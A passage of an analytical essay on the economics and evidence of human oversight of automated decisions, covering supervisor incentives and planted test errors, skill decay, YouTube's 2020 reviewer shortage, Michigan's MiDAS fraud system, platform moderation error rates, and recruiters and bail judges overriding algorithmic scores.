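At a 10% error rate, the bonus is worth paying. At 0.1%, a check is worth less than the effort it takes, so nobody should check. In the middle row, a check costs £1 of effort and saves £8, so both sides could gain from it, yet the firm would have to pay about £125 to get it. Almost all of that money would reward the supervisor for the machine's accuracy.

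Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, lists three ways a rational firm might respond: it may delay adopting the better machine, let it work unsupervised, or prefer a less reliable machine that keeps people engaged. In the example, the third option can be the cheapest. A machine with an 8% error rate and a careful supervisor costs the firm about £31 per decision in errors and bonuses, while a machine with a 3.5% error rate costs £35 without a supervisor and about £42 with one. Once the better machine's error rate falls below about 3%, however, running it unsupervised is cheapest.

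Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, found the same mechanism in a model of investment. Better AI makes success more likely even if the worker shirks, which raises the worker's rent (pay beyond what would compensate for the effort). In the example, a careful supervisor's rent rises from £11.25 to £123.75 per decision when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

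The expense assumes that pay cannot be negative. At the 1% error rate, a fine of £125 for each error would give the supervisor the same incentive to check, and a wage of £1.25 per decision would cover both the effort and the expected fines. Few employees would accept a job in which one mistake cost them the wages from a hundred decisions.

### Can a cleverer bonus solve it?

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove two results about pay that depends only on whether final answers are correct. The first is that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers and workers are indifferent to risk, the average payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. The second covers every payment rule that never pays less for more correct answers, including bonuses for a perfect record and spot checks on a random sample.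 The payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but the guaranteed growth is much slower, proportional to the logarithm of 1/p for workers indifferent to risk. The second proof requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every level of accuracy, whereas a real firm could change its rule when it bought a better machine.

Before the limit, the choice of rule greatly affects what the firm pays. Suppose the supervisor checks 1,000 decisions a week and receives £2,500 for any week with at most one error. If the machine gets 1% of decisions wrong, a careful supervisor lets through an average of two errors a week and earns the bonus about four weeks in ten. The firm therefore pays an average of about £1,015 a week for £1,000 worth of effort. A supervisor who approves everything lets through about ten errors a week and almost never earns the bonus. If the firm instead paid a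 bonus for each correct decision, it would have to spend nearly £125,000 a week to get the same effort.

The weekly bonus works because ten errors a week are enough to tell the two supervisors apart. If the machine made only one error every hundred weeks, even a supervisor who never looked would have a perfect record in 99% of weeks, and the bonus for a perfect week would have to be about £126,000. The cost rises when there are few errors in each pay period, so the paradox should be mildest where one person checks many decisions and the firm soon learns the right answers. It is most severe where errors are rare even over a year.

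Knowledge at Wharton recommends machines that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, which helps for the same reason. If the machine is wrong in 12% of the cases it marks as uncertain, the smallest bonus needed per correct decision in those cases is about £10, even if its overall error rate is 1%.

### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm make some errors on purpose. It replaces a small share of the machine's answers with wrong ones, called sentinels, whose correct answers it already knows. The supervisor receives a bonus for each sentinel corrected. If the share of sentinels is ρ and the bonus is b, a supervisor who is indifferent to risk chooses the effort e at which

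ρ · b · q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q(e) is the chance of catching an error and c(e) is the cost of effort, so the equation balances the gain from slightly more effort against its cost. The machine's error rate does not appear in it, so the incentive no longer weakens as the machine improves.

In the earlier example, the firm could plant errors in 5% of cases and pay £25 for each one corrected. The supervisor would then earn an average of 0.8 × 0.05 × £25 = £1 per careful check, which just covers the effort, however accurate the machine is.

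This solves the incentive problem but does not make checking a good machine worthwhile. Out of 1,000 cases, 950 are genuine. At a 1% error rate, the supervisor catches about 7.6 real errors and the firm pays £1,000 in bonuses, or about £130 per real error caught. At a 0.1% error rate, each costs about £1,300 to find, which is more than the £1,000 it would have cost if missed. The firm must also pay to prepare the planted errors and must make sure that none reaches a customer.

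The firm could avoid planting errors by paying a bounty for each genuine error the supervisor corrects. At a 1% error rate, a bounty of £125 again costs £1 per check on average. This does not contradict the theorems, because the bounty depends on the machine's answer as well as on whether the final answer was right. But at a 0.1% error rate, the same average cost would mean a bounty of £1,250, which a careful supervisor would earn about once in 1,250 checks. The supervisor's income would then be very uncertain, whereas payments for catching sentinels are smaller and more frequent.

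Bounties and sentinels both reward corrections without penalising false overrides, so in a yes-or-no task a supervisor could collect every bonus by reversing every answer. This cannot happen in Yin and colleagues' model, because its supervisors never change a correct answer. Real supervisors do, and paying them to find errors will probably make them object more often. The firm would therefore need to check some overrides and deduct pay for the false ones, or the bonus might increase the false-override rate as much as the detection rate.

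The remedy also fails if supervisors can recognise sentinels and pay attention only to those. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the machine's genuine past mistakes, which look like any other case. But a machine that rarely fails makes few of them, and a newer version may no longer make the same ones. The firm could invent errors instead, but these may look artificial. According to the paper, the incentive can still work when supervisors suspect that a case is planted, as long as they cannot be certain.

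Bainbridge had already considered artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators attentive, but thought this was a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system. She cited a study in which a computer aid worsened overall performance because operators made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well. Her objection is weaker when supervisors know that the firm plants errors and that the machine's ordinary answers are still good. It remains serious when people have to act quickly on the machine's output.

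Yin and colleagues tested their method on data from an American election survey and on protein data, where the task was to estimate a statistic from labels that people had checked. For the same precision, it cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey and about 70% less on the proteins. The tests used real data but simulated the workers, assuming a formula for how effort responds to pay and how detection responds to effort. They therefore don't show whether a bonus can keep a person alert past Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

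### Workers who decide whether to check

Many employees also choose whether to use the machine. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result. The worker weighs their own benefit from success against the effort, while the employer bears most of the loss from failure.

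With the paper's illustrative values, a worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the machine succeeds 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. If doing the task by hand takes effort worth 2, manual work is worth 2.5 to the worker and unchecked delegation is worth 3.1. A worker who is bad at spotting the machine's errors will therefore delegate without checking, and the success rate falls from 75% to 65%. A better checker will delegate and check, which raises the success rate to about 80% if the paper's parameter for checking skill is 1.

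The switch to delegation can be abrupt. The worker who is bad at checking would still prefer manual work if the machine's success rate were 60%, but would delegate everything at 61%. This one-point improvement would lower the rate of successful work from 75% to 61%. Huang and colleagues prove that such jumps occur under fairly general conditions, because the value of delegating is proportional to how much the worker delegates, which makes it best to delegate everything or nothing.

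These workers know how often the machine fails and skip the check because it isn't worth their effort, so training them about automation bias would change nothing. In Skitka's experiment, training did reduce commission errors, which suggests that weighing effort against benefit does not fully explain the errors there. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with real data but do not test whether workers decide this way. A later section describes an experiment in which fact-checkers did put in less effort when they saw a machine's estimate.

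### Losing the skill to catch errors

Pay can affect how closely a supervisor watches, but the supervisor must also know what an error looks like. Bainbridge argued that this knowledge fades without use. A former operator who has spent years watching an automated process may handle it like a beginner, yet will have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. She also warned that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned the job by hand, and whose successors would never have that experience.

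In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own. They argue that overseeing these agents wears down the critical thinking and expertise that oversight requires. Their position paper reviews other people's evidence and adds no measurements.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they started using it in other colonoscopies. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, although each doctor had performed more than 2,000 procedures. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the fall and that the study has a published correction. The study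 also measured how well doctors worked without AI, which is not quite the same as how well they would catch its errors.

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, also offers a formula for the share of work that people must actively do to keep their skill constant:

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

where π is the machine's failure rate, γ is how fast skill decays and φ is how fast people learn from failures. The required share rises as failures become rarer. Bauer puts it at 75% for software development, with a failure rate of 30%, and at 92% for radiology, with a failure rate of 10%. If the radiology failure rate fell to 1% and nothing else changed, the share would be about 99%, which would leave the machine with almost no work to take over. These are calculations from assumed values and not measurements of how fast anyone loses skill.

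The formula is so demanding because it counts only the machine's failures as chances to learn. People can also practise on ordinary cases or simulated failures. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on simulators if that is impossible. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Planted errors could also give supervisors practice if the firm told them afterwards which ones they had missed.

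## YouTube and Michigan without human reviewers

Bonuses, planted errors and training are only possible if an organisation keeps its supervisors. YouTube operated without many of its reviewers for part of 2020, and Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer program accuse people of fraud on its own from 2013 to 2015. Both later brought people back. Each also became stricter at about the time it lost its people, so a simple comparison of before and after can't separate the effect of losing them from the effect of becoming stricter.

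### YouTube, April to June 2020

YouTube's software scans each video as its owner uploads it. According to YouTube, the software normally passes suspicious videos to human reviewers. It generally removes a video without review only when its confidence is very high, as with spam or a copy of something that reviewers have already rejected. Reviewers therefore recheck videos that the software would reject, and YouTube wrote in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that they clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

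When the pandemic sent many reviewers home that March, YouTube saw two options. It could remove only as many videos as the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up, or it could let the software remove videos unchecked and accept that some would be harmless. It chose the second. For violent extremism and child safety it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Three strikes within 90 days end a channel, so to soften the effect on uploaders, YouTube stopped issuing strikes for most unreviewed removals.

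The 2019 removal figures below come from Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020), and those for 2020 come from Tubefilter (2020). The 2020 appeal figures come from The Verge Today, and the bottom row comes from Google's *Transparency Report*.

| | October to December 2019 | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
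| Appeals | 108,779 | about 166,000 | over 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 23,471 | about 41,000 | over 160,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 22% | 25% | 49% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Share of views that went to rule-breaking videos | 0.16–0.18% | 0.17–0.20% | 0.18–0.21% |

Half of the appeals succeeded, but the error rate across all removals was probably lower, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals and those with a good case were presumably more likely to appeal. The 1.4% in the next row would be the true error rate only if every wronged uploader had appealed and won. If the unappealed removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube took down about 5.6 million harmless videos that quarter. The true number is probably between 160,000 and 5.6 million, and it may be far above the lower figure, since reviewers normally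 clear millions of flagged videos a quarter. IBTimes' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* reported that the vast majority of the removed videos had broken the rules, which may be true, but the appeals cannot establish it.

Uploaders also have 30 days to appeal, so a video reinstated in one quarter may have been removed in an earlier one, as Google warns.

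The change between quarters is more informative than the level. The share of removals that uploaders appealed hardly changed, rising from 2.7% to 2.9%. If wronged uploaders were as likely as before to appeal and to win, the number of wrong removals roughly quadrupled and their share of all removals doubled. The real increase may have been larger, because uploaders who receive no strike have less reason to appeal. It may have been smaller, because YouTube put extra staff on appeals and so may have reinstated some videos sooner.

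The size of the increase in removals depends heavily on the baseline. YouTube removed 87% more videos than in the previous quarter, when removals were low. In April to June 2019 it removed almost 9 million, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), so the rise over the year was only about 27%. People stuck at home may also have uploaded more videos, and YouTube declined to say how many more.

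### Did fewer harmful videos get through?

Removing more videos should at least have reduced wrong acceptances. YouTube measures these with its violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules. It estimates the rate by having people judge the videos in a random sample of views. In the quarter when YouTube removed the most videos, the rate was about 0.20%, slightly higher than before, though the difference is within the margin of error.

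In *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, Barnett (2021) judged the sampling method sound. Google paid for his assessment, and he did not see the underlying data or evaluate how well the human reviewers judged the videos. The pandemic also left YouTube short of reviewers in the last two weeks of March and the first two of April, so part of the sample may be unrepresentative.

So there is no sign that the extra removals made YouTube's viewers safer than before. They may still have kept things from getting worse, since we don't know what the rate would have been if YouTube had cut back on reviewers without broadening its automated removals. The rate is also based on views rather than the number of videos removed. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* stated that 75% of the rule-breaking videos its software detected came down before they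 had ten views. Removing a few million more videos like that would hardly change the rate.

### Missing reviewers or a stricter rule?

An invented example can separate the two causes. Suppose 800 of a day's uploads break the rules. The machine flags 1,000 videos, of which 600 break the rules and 400 are harmless. When there are reviewers, they remove 90% of the flagged videos that break the rules and 5% of the flagged videos that are harmless.

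| Arrangement | Removals | Harmless videos removed | Rule-breaking videos left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check the 1,000 flagged videos | 560 | 20 | 260 |
| No reviewers, machine removes only the 310 videos it is surest about | 310 | 10 | 500 |
| No reviewers, machine removes all 1,000 flagged videos | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| No reviewers, machine flags and removes 2,000 videos | 2,000 | 1,300 | 100 |

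In the last three rows, the same reviewers are gone and only the machine's cut-off differs. Without reviewers, the organisation can no longer keep both kinds of error fairly low. YouTube's published figures do not show whether it was in the third row or the fourth, because "a wider net" could mean that it removed everything the software used to send to reviewers, or that it also flagged more videos. The steep rise in extremism and child-safety removals was probably due partly to a deliberate change of standard, since YouTube said it had accepted lower accuracy in those areas in particular.

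Facebook had also sent its reviewers home, and the results varied by subject. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, reported that the company acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the same quarter, up from 9.6 million, and credited better detection software in several languages. For suicide and self-injury, where Facebook relied heavily on people, the number fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. Losing reviewers probably meant more wrong acceptances in this category, though Rosen said the company still dealt with the most harmful posts. The missing reviewers cannot explain the whole decline, because the number had been 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 and most of the drop came before April. Facebook often could not offer appeals that spring,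 so it has no figures on wrong removals to compare with YouTube's.

By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. According to *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020), its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that a significant proportion of the additional videos removed had broken no rules.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Unlike YouTube, which lost its reviewers in an emergency, Michigan planned to save on staff. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that the recession that began in 2008 had left the state's unemployment agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion, and that auditors had found it might be failing to detect millions of dollars in overpayments. In October 2013 the agency replaced its 30-year-old computer system with MiDAS, the Michigan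 Integrated Data Automated System. Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) reports that the project cost about $44 million and that one of its aims was to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of the staff.

MiDAS compared benefit claims with other records, and where they disagreed it could find a claimant guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. Suspected frauds rose fivefold. The agency demanded a penalty of four times the disputed amount and could take it from wages and tax refunds. According to Charette, it sent notices worded so that an honest person could easily admit to fraud by accident, and some of its findings rested on missing or corrupt data. MiDAS also searched six years back, so some people had to answer for claims from 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

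One faulty rule compared the wages reported by employers and claimants. Employers reported wages quarterly and claimants reported them weekly, so the agency averaged the quarterly figure across the weeks. A worker might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter, truthfully reporting no wages. The employer would report $6,000, which averages about $462 a week over thirteen weeks, so the claimant would appear to have hidden earnings in all seven weeks of unemployment. The rule works for people with steady wages, but someone who has just lost a job has almost by definition earned unevenly. The US Department of Labor later prohibited using these averages as proof that a claimant had been working.

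The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015 and began to review the old ones. In 2016 it reviewed 22,427 automatic findings and concluded that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The often repeated 93% comes from this partial review. The final figures are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

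| | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic findings, 2016 review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Automatic findings, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Findings with staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Findings with staff involvement, final count | 22,589 | 44% |

If the final count of automatic findings includes all those reviewed in 2016, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. Altogether, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70% of the total, and began refunding more than $20.8 million.

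None of these people had appealed. Claimants appealed only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total, although most of the accusations were wrong. Some never had a fair chance to appeal. *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had not given proper notice to the people it accused. The auditor also found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. The appealed findings were therefore wrong more often than the rest, as one would expect, but most of the rest were wrong too. YouTube never published a comparable review of the videos whose owners had not appealed.

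The agency said in August that in most of the latest reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to deceive anyone. In May it had attributed most of the reversals up to then to averaged wages, which fits poorly with the August explanation. Either way, these people should not have received a fraud penalty. Some of them lost homes or went bankrupt, and in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them.

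### What the investigators missed

The error rate was 85% without human involvement and 44% with it, but this doesn't show that human involvement reduced errors. MiDAS settled some cases by itself and sent others to an investigator, and the referred cases may have been stronger or weaker from the start. The agency's count of cases with some staff involvement also changed, from about 28,000 in May 2017 to 22,589 by August.

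A more serious problem is that the figures include only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. If an investigator cleared the claimant, there was no finding to review. The 44% is therefore the share of errors among the findings that investigators upheld, and we can infer little from it about how many errors they caught.

| False accusations among the 1,000 referred | Cleared by investigators | Detection rate | Findings later reversed |
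|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 732 | 86% | 44% |
| 500 | 107 | 21% | 44% |
| 440 | 0 | 0% | 44% |

The same reversal rate could come from diligent investigators working with very poor material or from investigators who approved whatever the machine sent them. Telling these apart would require knowing how many claimants the investigators cleared.

Even when an investigator had handled a case, a fraud finding was only slightly more likely than not to stand, so an investigator's involvement was a poor safeguard for the accused. The reasons for the reversals help explain this. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) classifies the 6,872 findings the agency had reversed by May. It attributes 72% to averaged wages. In 15%, the agency had obtained new information by contacting the claimant, and in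 7.5% it used information that had arrived after the decision. In 5% there had been no overpayment, which rules out fraud, and the state's hearing office had sent back the remaining 0.5%.

The largest group of errors therefore came from a rule that the agency itself was applying, and an investigator who followed it carefully would have reached the same wrong answer as the program. The cases without an overpayment look more like ordinary mistakes, but they make up only about 2% of those reviewed. The 15% are more awkward for the staff, since anyone who reached the claimant could have learned the missing facts. Supervisors often have to ask for their private information in this way. According to Michigan Public's *State review*, after August 2015 the agency had staff make every fraud determination and contact the claimant or employer when they needed more information.

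The averaging cases may also make the investigators look worse than they were. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers were often unwilling to do. Some of those claimants may have committed fraud that nobody could prove any longer. Reversing an unproven penalty is still right, but it does not show that the investigator had accused an innocent person.

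Charette suspects that staff also hesitated to question the computer, and cites an article by the judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar about disability ratings for American veterans. People overrode only 2% of the 1.4 million ratings an automated system produced, although it significantly overestimated what the veterans should have received (MiDAS, by contrast, was too harsh). The low override rate suggests such hesitation only because the system had a known fault, since an accurate system would also need few overrides.

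### Michigan with the controls switched off

In spring 2020 Michigan's unemployment rate reached 22.7%, and 3.5 million people claimed benefits during the pandemic. The agency removed the fraud controls from MiDAS to pay people faster. Bridge Michigan reported that a state audit later estimated that $10.2 billion, about a quarter of the $40 billion paid out, had gone to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible. The consultancy Deloitte estimated that $2.8 billion had gone to probable impostors and $5.7 billion to people who had probably deliberately misrepresented their circumstances.

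This looks like the opposite error, on a far larger scale. The fraud estimates alone come to $8.5 billion, which is hard to explain without many wrong acceptances. But the missing controls weren't the only cause. Claims surged within weeks, the federal government extended benefits to groups such as part-time and self-employed workers, and the eligibility requirements changed several times. "Potentially ineligible" is also a loose category that may include people who deserved the money.

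The agency also wrongly refused claims, and earlier audits found that it had again unfairly accused many honest applicants. In July 2021 it told about 700,000 people that it had to revalidate their claims, and some 400,000 people later received repayment waivers. An organisation that pays first and checks later can turn a mistaken payment into a repayment demand that a poor household cannot meet. The wrong acceptance then does more harm than the loss of the money alone, and much of that harm falls on the claimant.

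### Large platforms in 2025 and 2026

TikTok now routinely moderates uploads much as YouTube did in an emergency. In the first half of 2026 it removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union, 94.1% of them automatically, without human review, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Most people whose uploads are removed therefore get a human review only afterwards, if at all.

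The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires platforms to report the error rate of their automated moderation. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 had been "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. The company removed about 112 million items in that period, and if 93.8% of those removals were automatic, a 2.4% error rate would mean around 2.5 million wrong removals. The rate would be good evidence if independent people had rechecked a random sample of decisions. If TikTok instead counted a decision as correct unless someone successfully appealed it, the figure would have the same weakness as YouTube's 1.4%. Accuracy on removals also doesn't measure how many harmful videos the software missed.

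Appeals give higher rates, as they did in 2020. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the Digital Services Act took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them.

The law also lets users take a dispute to an independent body, and these bodies hear complaints about both kinds of error. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers six platforms over the year to March 2026, though most of the disputes concerned Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. When the Centre's staff could examine the post, they disagreed with the platform in 52% of nearly 600 cases where it had removed the post, and in 63% of more than 2,100 cases where it had left up a reported post. For hate speech, the two rates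 were 45% and 70%. The Centre also decided more than 7,000 disputes for the user by default because the platform had not sent the material. These default decisions are not evidence of error, and including them would raise the overall overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

These disputes come only from people who cared enough to file them, so the gap between 63% and 52% does not mean that platforms leave up harmful posts more often than they remove harmless ones. The Centre overturned 41 of the 83 TikTok removals it examined, but this does not contradict the company's own rate, because 41 disputed videos could easily be among 2.5 million mistakes. The Centre's overturn rates also combine automatic decisions with moderators' decisions, so they cannot show whether TikTok's remaining moderators make fewer mistakes than its software.

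## Hiring managers and judges who overrule a score

We can't tell from Michigan's figures whether investigators who disagreed with the computer were usually right. The evidence from hiring and bail is better because researchers can see both the score and the person's decision. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studies recruiters who saw each applicant's result on a job test, and *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies judges who saw each defendant's risk score. Both papers examine whether people overrode the score because they had private information or because they were mistaken. At the time, even the person deciding may be unable to tell which it is.

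### Recruiters and a job test

The 15 firms in the hiring study all recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The company that sold them the test supplied the data anonymously, so Hoffman and colleagues say only that the work resembles data entry, call-centre work or the marking of standardised tests. Among workers who had left, the median stay was 99 days, including several weeks of paid training at the start.

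Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about computer skills, personality, reasoning and situations at work. The test company had correlated earlier answers with later performance, and it used the results to rate each new applicant green (48%), yellow (32%) or red (20%). The firms encouraged recruiters to take the colour into account but let them hire whomever they preferred.

The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed just over 25% longer, and the share who lasted a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. Recruiters could ignore the test throughout, so these figures measure the combined effect of the test and the recruiters' decisions. They don't show whether the firms would have gained more by requiring recruiters to follow the test.

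To find out, the researchers counted overrides, which they call exceptions. A recruiter makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while leaving a green one unhired, or a red applicant while leaving a yellow or green one unhired. Some recruiters have few green applicants to choose from, so the researchers divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies.

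Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs. A recruiter who hires four greens and one yellow has passed over six greens for that yellow, which counts as six exceptions. The most exceptions possible is 50, from hiring five yellows over all ten greens, so the exception rate is 12%. With three greens and two yellows, the rate would be 28%. The actual average across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants was 22%, and some recruiters consistently made more exceptions than others.

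### If the recruiters had known better

A high exception rate is not evidence of bad judgement, because a recruiter who learns a lot from interviews should often disagree with a questionnaire. Hoffman and colleagues wrote down a model to separate the possibilities. The recruiter's satisfaction from hiring someone is

U = (1 − k)a + kb

where a is the applicant's value to the firm and b is anything else that appeals to the recruiter. This might be a shared hobby, or a good impression that the recruiter wrongly takes as a sign of ability. The weight k, between 0 and 1, measures the recruiter's bias, which in this model includes honest mistakes.

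An unbiased recruiter (k = 0) makes an exception only when private information outweighs the colour score. Among unbiased recruiters, those with better information make more exceptions and better hires. Bias also leads to more exceptions, but to worse hires. So if private information were the only reason for exceptions, recruiters who made many exceptions should have hired workers who stayed longer.

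Workers left sooner when their recruiters overruled the score more often. Among recruiters at the same location, with similar applicants and a similar number of jobs to fill, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed about 6% less time. A firm whose recruiters rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its workers an estimated 15% longer than one whose recruiters often did (the 90th).

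Exceptions also reduced a location's gain from the test. At a location with the average exception rate, the test lengthened employees' stays by just over 25%. Where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average, the gain was only about 9%.

These recruiters may still have had some useful private information. The result implies only that bias or error outweighed it among those who made the most exceptions. Recruiters were not randomly assigned to follow or ignore the test, so two explanations that would not fault their judgment needed checking.

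First, the data do not include job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a recruiter who then hired a yellow one would appear to have made an exception. The researchers therefore looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where all the green applicants are less likely to have declined, and the pattern remained.

The other possibility is that the green applicants may have been unusually weak. A recruiter who noticed this would be right to hire a yellow applicant, even one who might leave sooner than the location's usual hires. To test this, the researchers compared yellow workers with green applicants who had been passed over for them but were hired at the same location in a later month. If the recruiters had chosen well, the yellow workers should have stayed longer. Instead, the greens stayed 4% longer. This estimate is too noisy to prove that the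 recruiters chose badly, but it gives no sign that they chose well. The evidence is stronger for red applicants hired as exceptions. The yellows passed over for them stayed about 12% longer than the reds did, and the greens about 14% longer.

This comparison also has a weakness, because it includes only passed-over applicants who eventually got a job, and they may have been better than those who never did.

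Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit exceptions, give recruiters more feedback on how their hires turn out, or tie recruiters' pay more closely to results. They also warn that limiting exceptions might demoralise recruiters and would hurt those who do have good private information. The recruiters they studied generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from a bad choice. Human judgement may add more in more skilled work, and they cite research by Li and Agha in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals provided valuable information that the applicants' CVs and other numerical measures lacked.

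### The defendants whose behaviour nobody sees

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Releasing someone who then misses court or commits a new crime is a wrong acceptance, and jailing someone who would have done neither is a wrong refusal. Only the wrong acceptances are visible, because a person in jail has no opportunity to miss court.

Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because they know the outcome (the "label") only for the cases that a decision maker selected. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes it to the data coming from the same decision system that people want to improve. Employers have the problem too, since they rarely learn how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. The passed-over applicants were useful to Hoffman and colleagues because they were an exception.

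The outcomes of released defendants are an unreliable guide to what jailed defendants with the same score would have done. A judge may have jailed one of two similar defendants because the file mentioned a threat to a witness. The released defendant was then probably the safer of the two, so using that defendant's outcome for both will make an algorithm that would have released both look better than it is.

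Researchers can get around this by comparing lenient and strict judges in courts that assign cases more or less at random, for instance by who is on shift, so that each judge sees similar defendants. Suppose each judge sees 1,000 defendants, and the lenient judge releases 900 while the strict judge releases 800. Researchers know how all 900 behaved, so they can have an algorithm pick the 100 riskiest of them to jail and compare the remaining 800 with the strict judge's 800. If fewer of the algorithm's 800 missed court, the algorithm made better choices than the strict judge about whom else to detain.

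Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions of failure to appear in court, at equal release rates. Angelova and colleagues, who build on this approach, describe it as influential work showing that an algorithm can substantially outperform a judge working alone. But judges who have seen the algorithm's score might do better than either a judge or the algorithm alone, by following the score in most cases and overriding it when they have relevant information that the algorithm lacks.

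### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova and colleagues tested this possibility in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm used facts such as age, criminal record and pending charges to give each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining the roughly 16% of defendants who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest and releasing the rest.

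The judges rejected 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often, the judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, with roughly as many overrides towards jail as towards release.

Judges received the scores in a report that also contained information the algorithm did not use, including details of the charges and whether the defendant had a home and a telephone. A pretrial officer could add concerns, such as a threat to the community. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The researchers obtained the reports, so they could read most of what the judges had relied on. In most jobs, a supervisor's private information is hidden from researchers as well as from the algorithm.

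Defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested than those released in line with it. The overrides were not necessarily mistakes, because a judge might agree that a defendant is risky and still think the risk worth taking.

To separate a judge's caution from a judge's skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The measure of the judge's discretion is

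ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

where M is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested for a new crime. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but prefers to jail more of them, will have a difference of zero. A positive difference means that the judge chose less accurately.

If the release rate stays the same, each additional defendant who misbehaves after release takes the place of a harmless one who stays in jail. An inaccurate judge therefore adds equal numbers of wrong acceptances and wrong refusals. A recruiter who makes a bad exception also adds one error of each kind, by hiring the worse applicant and turning away the better one. A second hurdle, by contrast, reduces wrong acceptances but adds wrong refusals.

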